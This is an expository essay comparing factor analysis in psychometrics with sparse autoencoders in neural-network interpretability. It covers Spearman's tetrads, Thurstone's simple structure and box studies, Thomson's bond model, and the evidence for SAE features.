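# Correlated latent factors and what psychometrics teaches about decomposing neural representations

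## Factor models and feature dictionaries

Factor analysis is a statistical method that describes the correlations among many measured variables using a smaller number of unmeasured ones, called latent factors. It comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where researchers have used it since 1904 to argue about intelligence and later about personality. Interpretability research, a much younger field, tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites those numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Both methods replace a long list of numbers with a sum of quantities that nobody observed directly. Researchers in both fields have disagreed about whether these quantities are causes at work in the mind or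 the network, or convenient ways of summarising it. This disagreement is hardest to settle when the hidden quantities are correlated, as verbal and mathematical ability tend to be in schoolchildren.

### From a table of correlations to a factor

Factor analysis began with a problem that can be shown in a small table. The English psychologist Charles Spearman took the class rankings of boys at a preparatory school, adjusted them for age, and compared them with the boys' ability to tell musical tones apart and their standing in music lessons. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) reported the correlations below. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the boys in the same order, and 0 means that a boy's rank on one doesn't help predict his rank on the other. The bottom row gives each measure's loading on a single common factor, explained below.

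| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | | |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | | | |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | |
| Loading | .96 | .88 | .80 | .75 | .67 | .65 |

Every coefficient is positive. A boy who did well in Classics tended to do well in everything else, including telling two tones apart. Spearman held that a correlation too large for chance indicates something the two series have in common. His example was two men whose fortunes rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock. He also noticed that the coefficients decrease from left to right and from top to bottom of the table, apart from two ties and one reversal (mathematics correlates slightly more strongly with music than with pitch).

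A single common factor would produce such an order. Suppose that one unobserved quantity contributes to all six measures, each to its own degree, and that the measures share nothing else. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their loadings. English, with a loading of .80, and pitch, with a loading of .67, should correlate at .54, which is what Spearman found. French and pitch should correlate at .59, and the observed value is .65. All fifteen products are within .06 of the observed correlations, so six loadings approximately reproduce fifteen correlations. Among boys with the same value of the factor, the six measures would hardly correlate.

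The fit is less decisive than it looks. Spearman's sample was thirty-three boys, and the figures for pitch and music include only the twenty-two who took music lessons. In samples this small, the sampling error of each coefficient is larger than the misfit, so the table could not have ruled out a second, weaker factor. Spearman himself left some room for one when he attributed the correlations between dissimilar subjects to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". In the same school, he also found that two Latin exercises shared something that they did not share with two French exercises.

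Overlaps of this kind turned out to be common, and in 1931 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave up the restriction to one general factor. Thurstone, in *Multiple Factor Analysis*, wrote a person's score on a test as a sum over several abilities, each multiplied by its loading in that test. If test *a* has loadings a₁, a₂, a₃ on three uncorrelated factors, and test *b* has loadings b₁, b₂, b₃, their correlation is

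r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃.

Two tests correlate strongly if they draw heavily on the same abilities. Factor analysis also applies to variables other than tests. Thurstone found four factors in a table of correlations between the interests of eighteen professions, and named them interest in science, language, people and business. Engineering had a high loading on science and a rather low one on language, and law had the reverse.

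### The factor model

The modern notation packs all of this into one line:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of *p* observed scores for one person, rescaled so that each variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The vector ξ (xi) holds that person's factor scores, which are their values on the *m* common factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with one row for each variable and one column for each factor. The last term, ε, holds the part of each score that the common factors do not account for, such as a skill specific to one test or the effect of a bad morning. The usual assumptions, as stated in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026), are that there are fewer factors than variables, that ξ and ε both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and that the two are independent of each other.

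From these assumptions the correlations between the observed variables follow. Since ξ and ε are independent, their contributions simply add, and the correlation matrix of x must equal

ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ.

Φ (phi) is the table of correlations among the factors, with ones on its diagonal, and Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns exchanged. Ψ (psi) holds the variances of the unique parts. In the ordinary model Ψ is diagonal, which means that the unique parts of different tests are uncorrelated, so the common factors must explain every correlation between two different tests. With a single factor, the formula for these correlations reduces to Spearman's product of loadings. The formula's diagonal entries divide each test's variance into common and unique parts. Classics has a loading of .96, so the common factor accounts for about 92 per cent of its variance (the square of the loading), compared with about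 42 per cent for music.

Correlations between factors appear as nonzero off-diagonal entries in Φ. Psychologists call factors orthogonal when they require the factor scores to be uncorrelated, which makes those entries zero, and oblique when they let the scores correlate. Suppose a vocabulary test loads .8 on a verbal factor and nothing else, and a puzzle loads .7 on a spatial factor and nothing else. If the two factors are orthogonal, the tests do not correlate. If the factors correlate at .5, the tests correlate at .8 × .5 × .7 = .28, even though neither factor affects both tests. An analyst who required orthogonal factors would have to explain that correlation with different loadings.

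Fitting the model means choosing Λ, Φ and Ψ so that the implied matrix comes close to the observed one. The choice is not unique, because one can rotate the factor axes and adjust the loadings without changing the implied matrix. Even when the loadings are known exactly, they do not fully determine a person's factor scores. Thurstone proposed simple structure as a criterion for choosing among solutions that fit equally well, and psychologists still use it. Each variable should have large loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the others, so that one can name a factor from the tests that load on it. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) describes how loadings that tie each test almost entirely to one factor can account for less of the variance the tests share.

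Revelle and Rocklin wrote in *Multivariate Behavioral Research* that researchers rotate towards simple structure to get factors that are useful to theory, and that nobody would bother merely to summarise data. They regarded simple structure as helpful for this purpose but not strictly necessary. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher goes further and sets chosen loadings to zero before fitting, which turns the pattern into a hypothesis that the data can contradict.

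### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. It can be viewed as a point in 512-dimensional space or, in psychometric terms, as one token's scores on 512 tests, although nobody designed these tests.

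Reading such a vector entry by entry sometimes works when the entries are the outputs of individual neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of entries. The best-known evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", which suggests that there is a direction for gender and another for royalty.

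*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalized this idea. If a network represents features linearly, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Only this last step has to be linear, so the computation that detects French text or an insult can be arbitrarily complicated.

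A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. If each feature is absent from most inputs, several overlapping features are rarely present at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors.

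*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that share a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only the difference *h* = f₁ − f₂. The readout takes *h* as the value of the first feature when *h* is positive, and −*h* as the value of the second when *h* is negative. This is exact unless both features are present, in which case *h* is 0 and both seem absent. At *p* = 0.05, that happens on average once in 400 inputs, and the readout captures about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature. A linear readout can capture at most half, however rare the features are. These figures assume that the two features are independent. If they tended to occur together, both would be present more often and the readout would be less accurate.

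Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When all features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. So superposition occurs in trained networks under some conditions. But these networks were tiny and their features synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, though most work with sparse autoencoders assumes it.

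### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, the goal is to find both the directions and their strengths for each input. Without a further condition, this problem has no unique solution, because with 512 equations and 32,768 unknown strengths, infinitely many combinations would reproduce the same vector. Sparsity, the requirement that nearly all the strengths be zero, can make the problem solvable.

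An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. Ordinary autoencoders have a code shorter than the input, so they must compress. *Position* (2025), an essay on the uses of SAEs, contrasts this with the sparse kind, in which the code may be longer than the input provided that only a few of its entries differ from zero. In the notation of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, a typical SAE consists of two short steps:

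z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

In the first step, the encoder subtracts a constant vector b from the activation vector x, multiplies the result by a matrix W, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The output is the code z. The second step multiplies z by the dictionary D, each column of which is one direction in activation space, and adds b back to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, D and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many activation vectors.

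There are two common ways of keeping the code sparse. The older one adds a penalty to the loss, which then reads, much as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it,

‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and β sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. The dictionary directions all have length 1. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty by making the code smaller and the directions longer. A side effect remains: the penalty also falls when an active entry shrinks, and Shi and colleagues point out that strengths estimated in this way come out too low. The TopK rule avoids the penalty by keeping the *k* largest entries for each input and setting the others to zero, so that the researcher chooses the number of active directions outright.

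Feature dictionaries can contain many thousands of directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. For Pythia-70m, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a public SAE with 32,768 directions, 64 for every dimension of the activations. An SAE in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 directions and a *k* of 64, so fewer than one in a thousand are active on any token.

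The encoder is deliberately simple. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods for finding sparse codes, which search step by step for the best combination of features. They preferred the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network's own layers, which are about as simple as the encoder, could never access. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that its proponents did not test it.

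A dictionary direction is only a candidate feature at first, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and training produces that many directions however many features the network has. Factor analysts face the same difficulty in choosing the number of factors, a question Thurstone put before all others.

### How the two models line up

The central equations of factor models and feature dictionaries, x = Λξ + ε and x ≈ Dz + b, have nearly the same form, and Peeters notes that one can regard the factor model as a linear autoencoder. A column of Λ lists how much each test score changes when one factor rises by a unit, and a column of D lists how much each entry of the activation vector changes when one entry of the code rises by a unit. Factor scores correspond to codes, and people correspond to tokens in context.

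| | Factor analysis of test scores | Sparse autoencoder on activations |
|---|---|---|
| One case | a person | a token in its context |
| Observed variables | test scores | entries of the activation vector |
| Weights | loadings, the columns of Λ | dictionary directions, the columns of D |
| Values for one case | factor scores ξ | code z |
| Where the zeros are | in the loadings (simple structure) | in the code (sparsity) |
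| How many | fewer factors than variables | usually more directions than dimensions |
| Assumed distribution | bell-shaped | mostly zero, otherwise positive |
| Correlation among them | explicit, in Φ | no term in the loss |
| What is left over | unique parts ε, with variances Ψ | reconstruction error, with no model of its own |
| What the fit must match | correlations across people | each activation vector |
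| Intervention | indirect at best | direct edits to the activation vector |

Simple structure and sparsity are the pair of terms most likely to mislead. Both require many zeros and make the result easier to name, but simple structure requires the zeros in the factor loadings, while sparsity in an SAE requires them in the feature activations. Under simple structure, a vocabulary test depends on few factors, though every person who takes it has some value on all of them. In an SAE, each token involves few features. Training does not push the entries of the SAE's dictionary directions toward zero, and under superposition one expects each direction to spread over many entries of the activation vector. A theorem or rule of thumb about one kind of zero therefore does not automatically hold for the other.

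The word "orthogonal" causes similar confusion. In psychometrics, orthogonal factors have scores that do not correlate across people. In the superposition literature, orthogonal features have directions at right angles in activation space, which is a property of D and does not determine which features occur together. A network could represent "written in French" and "mentions Paris" with perpendicular directions even though the two occur in the same texts. The factor model includes correlations between factors as the parameter Φ. The standard SAE loss has no corresponding term, so any correlation between features can only be measured afterwards, from the codes.

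Classical factor analysis, like principal component analysis, returns at most as many directions as there are observed variables. Shi and colleagues say this is why researchers who believe in superposition turned to larger dictionaries. However, a collection of factor models can exceed this limit. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted factor models directly to the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They divided activation space into up to 32,000 regions and gave each region its own centre and ten-factor model. Each region has far fewer factors than dimensions, as in psychometrics, but the largest models each have 352,000 vectors, counting both centres and loadings, which is more than the SAEs above contain.

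Assumptions about the distribution of factor scores matter because they determine whether the data can single out one set of axes. A round, bell-shaped cloud of scores looks the same however the axes are rotated, but a cloud in which most values are zero does not. The SAE's assumption that most values are zero is only approximate. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines dictionary directions that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, more often than this assumption suggests, and concludes that they are not merely a fault of training.

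Factor models and SAEs also treat noise differently. A factor analyst expects part of every test score to be unrelated to the common factors, estimates the size of that part, and assumes that the unique parts of different tests do not correlate. An SAE's error is whatever the reconstruction missed, and the loss does not prevent it from containing features that the dictionary failed to pick up. Experimenters who want to preserve the network's behaviour therefore add the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replaces the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction plus the stored error, so the network's output is at first identical to its output without the SAE.

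The largest practical difference is that researchers can routinely change one factor or feature in a network by a chosen amount, leave everything else as it was, and run the same input again. A psychologist can teach a child or deprive an adult of sleep, but cannot intervene on a person this precisely. The experiment just described sets a single entry of the code to zero, leaves the stored error unchanged, and runs the later layers on the altered vector. Shafran and colleagues make similar edits with factor models, moving an activation vector towards the centre of a region or shifting it along the loadings. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE's training loss involves only the activation vectors. The effect of such an edit on the network's later layers is therefore evidence that was not used to fit the SAE.

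## The case that factors and features are real

Realists about factors think that a good factor corresponds to something in the test-takers that they would still have if they had taken different tests or none. Spearman took this view of general intelligence, which he called *g* and thought was some sort of energy. Realists about features similarly think that the best SAE directions correspond to something the network itself computes and uses.

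The realist has to infer a hidden cause from an observed pattern. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, connects this reasoning to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are statistically dependent, some shared cause should account for the dependence. On this reading, researchers use factor analysis to infer an explanation, and they accept a somewhat worse fit to the data to get one.

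### Spearman's tetrads

Spearman and his students turned the product rule for a single factor into a check that works before anyone has estimated the loadings. Take four tests, divide them into two pairs, and multiply the correlations within the pairs. There are three ways of doing this. In an example of Johnson's, where the loadings are .8, .6, .5 and .4, the results are

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = .48 × .20 = .096

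r₁₃ × r₂₄ = .40 × .24 = .096

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = .32 × .30 = .096

The three products agree because each one multiplies the same four loadings. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad difference, and under a single common factor every tetrad difference is zero, apart from sampling error. Suppose fast handwriting also helped on tests 1 and 2, raising their correlation to .60. The top product would then be .12, and two of the three differences would no longer be zero. For Classics, French, English and mathematics in Spearman's school, the products are .53, .52 and .47, which is about as close as one could expect with thirty-three boys.

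Vanishing tetrads are a real finding, since six correlations chosen at random would almost never produce them. It is less clear that they point to a single cause. Thurstone raised several doubts in a 1933 address to the American Psychological Association, published as *The Vectors of Mind* (1934). He noted that a table that one factor can explain can equally be described with two factors, or ten. Similarly, a physicist may treat a particle's acceleration as one arrow or split it along three axes, and it makes no sense to ask how many accelerations there "really" are.

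Thurstone also complained about the way researchers used the criterion. It required that tests share nothing besides *g*, though Spearman's hypothesis did not. Most batteries failed because some pair of tests nearly always had something extra in common, such as a need for a large vocabulary. Supporters of *g* then threw out the offending tests until the rest passed, while opponents announced that *g* did not exist. Thurstone thought both were wrong, because a failed tetrad means only that the battery needs more than one common factor, and one of these may still be intelligence.

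Mixing the tests from several batteries that each passed could also produce a battery that failed. Each original battery then had its own general factor, and there was no statistical way to tell which was *g*. Thurstone's example was a set of twenty tests that William Brown had offered in support of Spearman. Thurstone found that two factors accounted for the correlations and that the tests fell into two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown identified the perceptual cluster with *g* and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that one could just as logically call the verbal cluster *g* and treat perception as the special ability.

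### Factors that survive a change of tests

Despite these objections, Thurstone hoped to find real causes behind the factors. He expected the isolation of mental abilities to turn out to be "essentially a problem in genetics". He proposed treating every category as temporary and redefining it from one experiment to the next. He thought some categories would end up as conventions, while others might prove so consistent that "some physical or even genetic significance may be attached to them".

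This kind of consistency became his main argument for simple structure, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a battery consists of three vocabulary tests and three spatial puzzles. Each test loads .8 on its own ability and 0 on the other, and the two abilities are uncorrelated. If an analyst runs the first axis through the middle of the battery, all six tests load .57 on the resulting general factor. If a fourth vocabulary test then replaces one of the puzzles, the middle shifts, and the vocabulary tests load .72 on the new general factor and the puzzles .36, even though the test takers' abilities are the same. If the analyst instead places the axes so that each test loads on only one of them, a vocabulary test loads .8 and 0 with either battery.

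A factor that depends on the mix of tests describes the battery rather than the people tested. If a factor corresponds to a cause in those people, it should reappear when the tests change, as long as the new battery still includes some tests that depend on it and some that do not. *Factor Analysis* (2004) draws the same contrast between components and common factors. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed variables, so changing the variables changes the components. Common factors can correspond to variables that exist independently of the tests, and under simple structure, different sets of tests from one domain can depend on the same factors.

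A factor can fail this test, so simple structure is more than a preference for tidy tables. But passing is weaker evidence than Thurstone hoped. If every battery used timed multiple-choice papers, a factor for speed at such papers would reappear each time, and a psychologist could easily mistake it for a mental ability.

### Boxes of known dimensions

With mental tests, nobody knows in advance which factors the method should find, so Thurstone tried it on boxes, whose dimensions anyone can measure. The best-known version used twenty made-up boxes and twenty scores calculated from their length *x*, width *y* and height *z*. Some scores depended on one dimension, such as *x*² or log *x*, and others on two or three, such as 2*x* + 2*y*. The first three factors he extracted matched none of the dimensions. After he rotated them to simple structure, each factor matched one dimension, and scores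 that did not depend on that dimension had loadings near zero on the factor.

R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* distinguishes this data set from a later one, for which Thurstone's laboratory measured thirty actual boxes and calculated twenty-six scores, including the diagonals and ratios such as *x*/*y*. The later set was meant to illustrate the invariance of the loadings. The dimensions were correlated in both sets, which matters for every later comparison with minds and networks. Thurstone remarked that a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide, so he let the factors correlate. The size of these correlations depends on which boxes are in the collection, but the area of a box's base depends on its length and width in any collection.

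The demonstration showed that factor analysis can recover real, correlated dimensions from scores that mix them, even when many of the scores violate the model's assumption that they are linear functions of the dimensions. But the case was favourable, because each dimension entered many scores and no score contained anything besides the three dimensions. Raymond Cattell and co-workers later did similar studies with balls and cups of coffee. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* credits all three studies with having a known answer to check against, but notes that each was a single demonstration.

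In a 1964 note on the scientific status of factors, John Overall listed several such studies, including some on bottles and geometric figures. One reply was Armstrong's *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (1967), in which a fictional character, Tom Swift, works for a metals company that has received 63 solid metal boxes. Swift knows nothing of geometry or metallurgy, so his staff measure everything they can think of: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-section, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. Five of these eleven measures (the three dimensions, density and cost per pound) determine the other six.

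Swift ran a principal component analysis, kept the components that explained more variance than a single measure, and required them to be uncorrelated. He got three, which accounted for 90.7 per cent of the variance, and named them compactness, intensity and shortness. Adding nine more properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, gave him five components, among them impressiveness and transference. Armstrong concluded that without a prior theory Swift could not tell a good result from a bad one. Thickness, width and length did separate when Swift kept four components instead of three, but only someone who already knew geometry would have had a reason to prefer that result.

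Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift's choices rather than the method. Armstrong had drawn the dimensions at random but required the width to be at least as large as the thickness, and the length at least as large as the width. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by this rule, thickness and width correlated at .60, so Swift was wrong to require uncorrelated factors. They then reanalysed a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had constructed on Armstrong's model. They used common factors instead of components, kept four factors, a number chosen by comparison with random data, and let the factors correlate. Some of the resulting loadings are below. Loadings above 1 are possible when factors correlate.

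| Measure | Thickness | Width | Length | Density/cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 1.06 | −.10 | −.10 | −.04 |
| Width | .03 | 1.02 | −.12 | .00 |
| Length | −.05 | −.08 | 1.06 | .00 |
| Cross-section | .00 | .74 | .36 | .00 |
| Volume | .81 | .17 | .13 | −.03 |
| Density | −.04 | −.02 | −.01 | 1.00 |
| Cost per pound | −.03 | −.01 | −.01 | .75 |

The estimated correlations between the three size factors ranged from .42 to .65. Allowing these correlations separated the dimensions more clearly. Width's loading on the thickness factor was .03, compared with .38 on the thickness component when the four components were uncorrelated. However, most of the errors in Swift's analysis seem to have come from keeping too few components, since his own four-component version had already found the three dimensions.

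Armstrong's point partly survives, because the corrected analysis still merges density and cost per pound, which are different properties, into one factor. Preacher and MacCallum explain that cost had only one measure of its own and density only two, and that the two properties seem to have been correlated in these data. That is a fair defence of the method, but a psychologist with two correlated abilities and too few tests for each would have the same problem, without knowing beforehand that the abilities were distinct. When Preacher and MacCallum applied their procedure to 24 mental tests taken by 145 Illinois schoolchildren, they found four correlated factors, for verbal ability, speed with numbers, spatial ability and memory. The pattern is clear and agrees with earlier analyses of the same data, but it doesn't rule out that one of the four factors merges two distinct abilities.

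Being easy to interpret is poor protection against such errors. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, presented an example whose factors seemed meaningful, although any measure of reliability would have shown they were worthless. Two-thirds of the 46 recent papers they surveyed reported no such measure. The case that factors are real therefore depends more on Thurstone's requirement that they reappear when the tests change than on whether anyone can name them.

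### The first claims for SAE features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They called themselves agnostic, but thought their results suggested that features had some existence beyond individual models. They also thought that interpretable directions, such as those in word embeddings, made it natural to suppose that some basic set of directions underlies them.

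They had no measure that, like the tetrads, would come out wrong if the supposition were false. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this did not generally track how interpretable the features were. They relied instead on reading examples, how often features were active, reconstruction error, and toy models whose true features they knew, just as Thurstone knew the dimensions of his boxes.

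The researchers made their detailed case for a few features, chosen because they were easy to check. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent when the feature was barely active to 98 per cent when it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. Its direction gave substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the feature did not correspond to any single neuron.

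Bricken and colleagues then trained a second network on the same data from a different random starting point and fitted a new SAE to it. Among the new features, they looked for the one whose activity correlated most strongly with the Arabic feature's across about 41 million tokens. The correlation was .91, and the match also responded to Arabic script. (How many features come back in this way is a separate question, which later seed studies took up.)

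They also tested how changing the feature affected the output. Setting it to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. After a prompt that counted from one to ten, holding the feature at its highest observed value made the network continue in Arabic script instead of with the next number. In 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues presented the same kind of evidence from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, and when they amplified it the model described itself as the bridge.

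The match between the two networks supports the reality of features by nearly the same argument Thurstone made for factors. If tokens correspond to people and neurons to tests, running the same tokens through both networks is like giving the same people two sets of tests and comparing their factor scores. Thurstone would have considered a correlation of .91 strong support for his argument.

But if a factor that survives a change of tests is a property of the people tested, as Thurstone reasoned, then a feature that survives a change of network is a property of the text. Arabic script is clearly a property of the text, since anyone can identify it from the characters alone. The match shows that both networks carry this information in a form that an SAE can extract, but not that either network uses it. The two networks also had the same design and training data, much like two test batteries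 by one writer.

Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE could in theory pick up structure in the training data that is irrelevant to what the network does. They answered this concern by showing that altering features changes the network's output. This evidence does not depend on Thurstone's inference, because it comes from altering the supposed cause rather than observing that it recurs. Thurstone also wanted evidence beyond the correlations. He wrote that once psychologists had defined the abilities, they should test whether training one improves another and work out how much of each a child gets from its parents.

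## The case that factors and features are convenient summaries

Opponents of realism accept the pattern of correlations, and usually the usefulness of the factor that summarises it, but reject the realists' inference from that pattern to a cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson wrote the classic objection in 1914, ten years after Spearman's table, though the war delayed its publication until 1916. Thomson asked whether Spearman's evidence for *g* could appear in data with no general factor.

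### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replaced schoolboys with dice. Suppose a boy's score on a test is the total of several dice, and some of the dice count towards more than one test. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have *c* of them in common, their scores correlate at

r = c / √(n₁n₂).

Two tests of 20 and 21 dice that share five of them should correlate at 5/√420, or .24.

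If the same dice count towards every test, this formula gives the steadily decreasing table that Spearman took as the sign of *g*. Thomson got nearly the same table without any dice that counted towards every test. His ten tests used 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards two to five. The resulting correlations differed by .016 on average from those of a design in which 19 dice counted towards all ten tests. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two sets of correlations apart.

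Thomson and his students then threw 5,220 dice for an imaginary class of 36 boys. At the time, Spearman tested for a single general factor by correlating columns of the table and correcting for sampling error. The corrected correlation should be 1 if there is such a factor. Four pairs of columns met Spearman's own rules for reliability, and their corrected correlations were between 1.00 and 1.11.

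Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand, and after Spearman's published reply he stressed that they were not random. They did not need to be random, since he was testing whether the criterion would detect that the general factor was missing. But the choice affects how plausible the alternative is, because if such tables arose only from carefully arranged overlaps, it would be odd to find them in one school after another.

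### A thousand small causes

In later versions Thomson left the overlaps to chance. Each test draws a random sample from a large pool of small, independent causes, which he called bonds. He was deliberately vague about what bonds were, but suggested they might be inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills or habits of thought. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 bonds of equal weight and four tests draw on it as follows.

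| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds drawn | 640 | 360 | 250 | 160 |
| Share of the pool | .64 | .36 | .25 | .16 |
| Square root of the share | .8 | .6 | .5 | .4 |

Test 2 draws its 360 bonds at random, so about 64 per cent of them, or 230, should also be in test 1. By the dice formula, the two tests correlate at 230/√(640 × 360) = .48. Tests 3 and 4 should share 40 bonds and correlate at 40/√(250 × 160) = .20. In general, *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that tests that draw shares p₁ and p₂ of the pool have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). The square roots in the bottom row therefore behave exactly like loadings on a single factor. They equal the loadings in the earlier tetrad example, so all six correlations are the same and the three products again equal .096.

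With a thousand bonds in the pool, random sampling would typically change the correlation of .48 by only about .015. Yet no single cause produces the correlation. On average, only nine of the bonds enter all four tests, and they contribute about .02 of the .48.

Thomson concluded that a hierarchy was "the natural order to be found among any set of correlation coefficients", provided that chance determined the bonds. This goes too far, because the calculation assumes that every test can draw on every bond. If verbal tests drew only on one half of the bonds and spatial tests only on the other, verbal tests would not correlate with spatial tests.

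Tredoux bases a realist reply on this assumption, and argues that a pool of bonds that can help with any task is already a general ability, divided into small pieces, and that the share of bonds a test draws on is its loading on *g*. On this view Thomson replaced *g* with "a gaggle of little gs". Tredoux is right that the model has generality built in. However, a thousand independent bonds do not amount to the more specific thing Spearman had proposed, a single quantity, such as mental energy, that differs from person to person.

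*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three other objections, which the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen raised. First, complex tests should load most highly on *g* because they draw on many bonds, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Second, some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas losing part of a common pool should impair every ability somewhat. These objections count against a model in which tests draw bonds evenly from one pool. A pool with separate regions might explain the specific impairments, but the correlations between regions would then need another explanation.

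None of this shows that general ability is a fiction, either. Thomson warned readers against "hastily and illogically" drawing that conclusion, and he thought the mathematics left its existence an entirely open question.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that mental abilities may correlate because they support one another, a mechanism that needs neither a general factor nor a common pool. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. The researchers compared the mind to a lake. An ecologist who measured water quality and the diversity of plants and animals in many lakes might find that all the measures correlate, and would consider whether the parts of each lake support one another before looking for a general lake factor.

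Their equation, which they call mutualism, adapts a standard model of population growth:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability *i*, aᵢ is its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others add.

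Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. Each person's limits were independent, with an average of 3, and every Mᵢⱼ was .05. Solving this case by hand shows that each ability settles at (Kᵢ + 0.2*T*)/1.05, where *T* is the sum of a person's sixteen limits. The abilities average 12, and any two correlate at .51. The simulated correlations were close to .5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The results were much the same when the researchers removed the mutual help and gave the limits a correlation of .5, as a proponent of *g* might. With independent limits and no help, the correlations were close to zero.

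They also divided the abilities into four groups, with strong help within each group and weak help between groups. Factor analysis then returned four correlated factors and a general factor above them, an arrangement psychologists also find in real test batteries.

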